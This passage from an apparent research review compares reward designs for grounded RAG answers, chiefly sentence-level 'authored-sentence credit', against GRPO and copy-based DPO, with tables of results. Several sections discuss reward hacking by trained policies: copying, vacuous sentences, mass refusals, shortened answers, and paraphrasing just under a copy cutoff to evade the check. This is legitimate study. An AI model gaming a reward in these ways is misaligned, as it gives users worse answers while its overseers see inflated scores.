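Pham and colleagues take a different approach and change which sentences can earn a reward. Their method, authored-sentence credit (ASC), doesn't need reference answers or a penalty weight. It scores each sentence in four steps:

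1. If at least half of the sentence's words are copied, its credit is 0.
2. The checker reads the sentence with the question in place of the passages. If it accepts the sentence, the sentence is vacuous and its credit is 0.
3. The checker reads the sentence with the passages and estimates the probability p that they support it. The credit is 0 if p is at most ½, and otherwise 1 − ln p / ln ½.
4. Training compares this credit with the credits of all the other sentences that the policy sampled for the same question, across all eight answers.

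The credit in step 3 rises with the checker's confidence, p. It is 0.26 when p is 0.6, 0.58 when p is 0.75, 0.85 when p is 0.9 and 1 when p is 1. A simple pass mark would give the same credit in all four cases. The researchers chose this formula because the credit falls below 1 in proportion to −ln p, a standard measure of how surprising it would be, given p, to learn that the sentence was supported.

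Step 4 fixes a problem in GRPO, which gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces copied sentences in good answers and discourages well-supported sentences in bad ones. About a third of the sentences sampled from the untrained models were in answers with exactly average rewards, so plain GRPO would leave them alone. Of the rest, it would reinforce 72.0% of the copied sentences, 58.8% of the vacuous ones and 75.5% of the grounded ones (authored, supported and not vacuous). The gap between copied and grounded sentences is so small that GRPO can hardly teach a policy to prefer its own writing.

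Suppose there are only two answers. Answer 1 has three supported sentences, one of them copied. Answer 2 has two supported sentences and one unsupported sentence. The probabilities below are made up.

| Sentence | Credit | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under ASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1, copied | 0 | 1 | −1.41 |
| Answer 1, two grounded sentences (p = 0.90) | 0.85 each | 1 | 0.61 |
| Answer 2, two grounded sentences (p = 0.95) | 0.93 each | −1 | 0.80 |
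| Answer 2, unsupported | 0 | −1 | −1.41 |

GRPO reinforces the copied sentence and discourages the two best ones. It would also give Answer 2 full marks if the policy deleted the unsupported sentence. Under ASC, a copied, vacuous or unsupported sentence always gets the lowest advantage in its group, and that advantage is negative whenever any sentence in the group earns credit.

### Results over 20 settings

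The researchers trained two Qwen and two Llama models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on questions from ASQA and RAGTruth. They tested each model on those two datasets and three not used in training, for 20 combinations of model and dataset. The three new datasets were ELI5, ClapNQ (search questions answered from Wikipedia) and ExpertQA (questions written by experts). For comparison, they also trained models with the KL penalty alone, with the copy penalty, and with a "sentence reward" that compares sentences as ASC does but checks only for support.

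Gemma-4-31B judged whether the passages supported each authored sentence, and a smaller checker that played no part in training counted the supported ones. These are averages over the five datasets for two of the models:

| Model | Training | Authored sentences without support | Supported authored sentences per answer | Words copied | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | None | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 4.9% |
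| Qwen3.5-9B | KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.03 | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.22 | 6.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.16 | 30.9% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ASC | 2.9% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 17.9% | 1.06 | 38.0% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | KL penalty | 12.5% | 1.10 | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Copy penalty | 12.2% | 1.41 | 15.5% | 7.0% |
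| Llama-3.1-8B | Sentence reward | 10.7% | 1.04 | 42.6% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ASC | 10.9% | 1.57 | 24.8% | 0.7% |

At the median of the 20 settings, ASC cut the error rate of authored sentences by 38%, compared with 31 to 36% for the other methods. It also increased the number of supported authored sentences by 46%, while the number of unsupported ones per answer fell in 16 of the 20 settings.

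The researchers counted a method as taking a shortcut if copying, vacuous sentences or refusals rose by more than 3 points, or if answers shrank below 85% of their original length. ASC never took a shortcut by this definition, but the other methods did in 55 of 60 cases. Raising the margin from 3 points to 10 reduces that count to 29. It also reduces the number of settings in which ASC has the lowest error rate among methods without a shortcut, from 18 of 20 to 8.

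On three of the four models, the sentence reward produced a slightly lower average error rate than ASC. ASC's advantage is therefore mostly that the model writes more in its own words, not that each of those sentences is more reliable.

### Do readers get better answers?

Two language models, Gemma and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, compared each method's whole answers with the untrained model's, with instructions to treat quoting as neither good nor bad. Counting each tie as half a win, ASC's answers won 51.0% of comparisons judged by Gemma and 49.1% of those judged by Mistral. The sentence reward was nearly level with ASC, at 49.5% and 48.0%. The KL penalty won about 43.5% with either judge, and the copy penalty won only 34.8% and 30.8%.

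The answers contain 46% more supported authored sentences but are no better overall. Some of the new sentences probably replace copied ones with the same content, and others may add details that nobody asked for. On the datasets with reference answers, the share of the reference's key points that an answer covered rose only from 45.0% to 46.8%, and exact match on ASQA stayed within a point of where it started.

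The human evaluations were small, but they favored ASC more. Two annotators, who didn't know which method produced each answer, preferred ASC to the untrained model in 22 of 75 pairs and the untrained model in 12, with the rest tied. By hand calculation, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in eight. Against the KL-penalty models, ASC won 28 pairs and lost 14, which is less likely to be chance.

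The annotators also labelled sentences from answers to 250 ELI5 questions, using Llama-3.1-8B as the model. For each question, they labelled one randomly chosen authored sentence from ASC and one from the untrained model. They found 24.8% of ASC's sentences unsupported, compared with 33.2% of the untrained model's (p = 0.01). This is good evidence that the improvement isn't just an artifact of the automatic judge, although the annotators found a smaller improvement than the judge did. The error rate fell by a quarter according to the annotators and by more than a third according to Gemma, from 27.9% to 17.4% for the same model and dataset.

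### Which parts of the method matter?

The researchers removed or replaced one part at a time on Qwen3.5-9B. Without the copy test, the share of copied words rose from 22.2% to 33.3%, which is more than the untrained model copied. Without the vacuity test, vacuous sentences rose from 13.3% to 19.1%, and the error rate on ExpertQA rose from 3.7% to 7.5%. When the researchers went back to comparing whole answers, the model wrote slightly more supported sentences, but its error rate rose on four of the five datasets.

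The evidence for graded credit is weaker. Replacing it with a pass mark raised the error rate on all five datasets, but only by 0.3 to 0.7 points. Two training runs of the full method that differed only in random seed had a larger gap on ASQA, with error rates of 3.4% and 4.5%. Most of the other variants were trained only once, so small differences between them may also be noise.

### What a policy could still exploit

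The copy test only compares words, so a close paraphrase counts as authored. A policy could learn to exploit this by copying just under half of each sentence or changing every fifth word, but this doesn't seem to have happened. 9.2% of ASC's authored sentences had a copy share just below the cutoff, compared with 11.3% for the untrained models, and close paraphrases became rarer in 17 of the 20 settings. But each model saw the training questions only once, and a longer run would give the policy more time to learn to exploit the test.

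ASC also discourages refusals, even when they are right. A refusal normally earns no credit, so training makes it less likely whenever another sentence for the same question earns credit. The trained models answered most of the questions that the untrained models had rightly declined. On 181 such questions, Gemma usually rated the refusal higher, and ASC won only 32.3% of the comparisons. Pham and colleagues suggest combining ASC with a separate reward for justified refusals.

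ASC also never checks whether a sentence answers the question. In the lottery example, the ASC model correctly explains how California taxes winnings, then adds how it pays out jackpots over 30 years. The added sentence can earn credit because the passage supports it. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) found a similar problem when it trained a model only on factual precision, the share of claims in a response that are correct. Precision rose by 24.7 points, but the trained model won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original, apparently because it added correct but less relevant facts. With a second reward for relevance, precision still rose by 23.1 points and the win rate reached 54.4%. ASC would probably benefit from a relevance reward too.

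### Would it work for dialogue?

Short replies are a problem for the copy test, because a run of five words can make up most of a sentence. One ASQA question asks what kind of series *Game of Thrones* is. A model trained with the KL penalty answers, "Game of Thrones is a fantasy series." Pham and colleagues classify this answer as copied, although the only five-word run it shares with the passages, "Game of Thrones is a", comes from a passage about a board game.

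The accounting example from FaithDial has the same problem. By hand calculation, the human reference answer, "Accounting has been called the 'language of business'", copies a run of seven of its eight words from the knowledge text, so ASC would give it no credit. The short paraphrase "Ah, accounting is called the language of business" would also fail, with five of its eight words copied. If the rule counted only runs of at least eight words as copying, both would pass, and the 31-word reply that repeats almost the whole knowledge text would still fail. A designer would need to choose this minimum for each dataset.

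Expressions of sympathy and follow-up questions would normally fail the support test, so ASC would train the policy to drop them unless a designer exempted sentences that make no factual claim.

Comparing sentences instead of answers would also matter less in dialogue. If every reply is one sentence, ASC's comparison is the same as GRPO's, so any benefit has to come from the tests.

### When copying is useful

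In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) treat copying as useful rather than a fault, and train models to do more of it. They argue that paraphrasing can introduce errors, and that a quotation is its own evidence because a reader can find it in the source. This matters most in fields like medicine, where a patient may be unable to tell whether a paraphrase has changed the meaning.

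They began with a comparison of six models on RAGTruth, in which the models that copied more hallucinated less. Six models are too few to separate the effect of copying from that of general ability. Pham and colleagues analyzed sentence-level labels, which are stronger evidence for the same point. Both groups conclude that copied sentences are safer, but they disagree about whether to encourage copying.

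Long and colleagues produce heavily copied answers in three ways. The first prompts a model to pick relevant sentences from the text and order them. The second also allows linking sentences of up to 15 words. In the third, one model writes an answer and another suggests revisions until enough of the answer is copied, for at most five rounds. A filter then removes answers that are unfaithful, irrelevant or hard to read, and a language model ranks the rest by how severe their hallucinations are. DPO trains the final model to prefer the best copied answer to the alternatives, which include ordinary paraphrased answers.

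This took only 365 questions with their texts, and each question gave about five preference pairs. The researchers tested the trained models on FaithEval, whose texts contain deliberately false statements that a faithful model has to accept. Llama-3-8B trained this way chose the answer that matched the text 92.8% of the time, compared with 80.2% for Context-DPO, the best rival method, and 71.4% for CANOE, which judged long answers by what questions a reader could answer from them.

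The comparison somewhat favors the copying method, because 241 of its 365 training questions came from FaithEval, though the researchers left those questions out of the test. Context-DPO was trained on another dataset, ConFiQA, and beat the copying method there by 5 to 8 points with Llama-3-8B, but the two were about level with Mistral-7B. On texts without false statements, the copying method raised average accuracy from 90.3% to 95.7%.

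The training also contained a strong accuracy signal. When the researchers knew the correct answer, they added it to the end of the preferred response and added wrong answers to other copied responses. Without this step, accuracy often fell nearly to the level of the untrained model. Copying also helped, since training without the copied responses gave worse results, but it would have achieved much less without the correct answers.

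Long and colleagues distinguish useful copying from "blind copying". In their tests, a decoding method called CoCoLex copied about 99% of its words from the text, but only 17.9% of its responses to FaithEval contained the correct answer. Their own model copied about 84% of its words, in much shorter runs, and 37.2% of its responses contained the answer. The difference may come from the filter, which checks relevance as well as faithfulness. The reward that Pham and colleagues criticize doesn't check relevance.

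Copying also works better when the text states the answer outright. On medical questions where experts readily agreed on the answer, the method raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 75.5% to 86.9%. On questions the experts needed to discuss, accuracy rose only from 48.9% to 51.3%, and for Llama-3.1-8B it fell slightly. The researchers also warn that the method needs a text that contains the answer, and that it will reproduce any errors in that text.

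For some uses, quotation is the goal. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) answers questions about more than 100,000 research papers by extracting passages word for word. The paper calls this "hallucination-free" because the system never writes its own sentences, but it can still choose the wrong passages. A small model trained for the task found 45% of the words that annotators had marked as relevant, and about a third of the words it extracted had not been marked.

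Pham and colleagues suggest that plain faithfulness rewards already suit applications that prefer quotation, but their own results give reason to doubt this. The model trained that way copied most of its words and lost 18 points of exact match. In a conversation, even the right quotation may be an incomplete answer. A user who asks whether adults can drive alone on a learner permit needs a "No" before the rule about supervising drivers, and the model has to supply that word itself.
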